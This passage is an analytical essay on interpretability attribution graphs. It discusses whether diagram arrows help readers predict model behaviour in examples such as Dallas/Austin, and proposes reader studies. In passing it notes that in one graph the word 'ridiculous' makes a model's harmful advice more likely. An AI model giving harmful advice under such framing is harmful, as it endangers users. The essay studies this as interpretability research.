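Without its arrows, the Dallas diagram is a feature list with five or six entries. It is much shorter than the original and has familiar names, unlike the arbitrary chunk names that slowed readers in the alien experiments. But a reader who sees only "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin" can't tell whether the model used Texas to reach the answer or merely represented it.

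The arrows and the tests that support them add one kind of reason, which is the feature's role in the computation. They let a reader predict that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento". They don't describe the pattern in the training data that created the connection, or justify using it. For example, the graph for the pill prompt shows that the word "ridiculous" makes harmful advice more likely, but not what in training caused this. A reviewer doesn't need a graph to see that the connection is unacceptable, and an engineer who wants to prevent similar connections would still have to look at the training.

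To test whether readers use the arrows, researchers could give one group the supernodes as a list and another group the full diagram, then ask both to predict what happens when someone suppresses or swaps a supernode. If the two groups did equally well, the arrows would not be helping readers make these predictions, even if they were accurate.

The case reports don't settle this, because the people who read the graphs also developed the method, picked the examples and named the groups. They say their interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since worked together on replications and extensions. This makes it less likely that only one team can make the method work, but these researchers are all specialists, and Anthropic, which developed the method, took part.

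An outside reviewer might group the features in the same graph differently, and so explain the output differently. To measure this, researchers could have several people group the same features independently, then compare the groups and the sentences they write. They could also add a false arrow to some diagrams and see who notices. An author who has spent hours with a graph would probably notice it, but someone who sees only six boxes has little to check it against.
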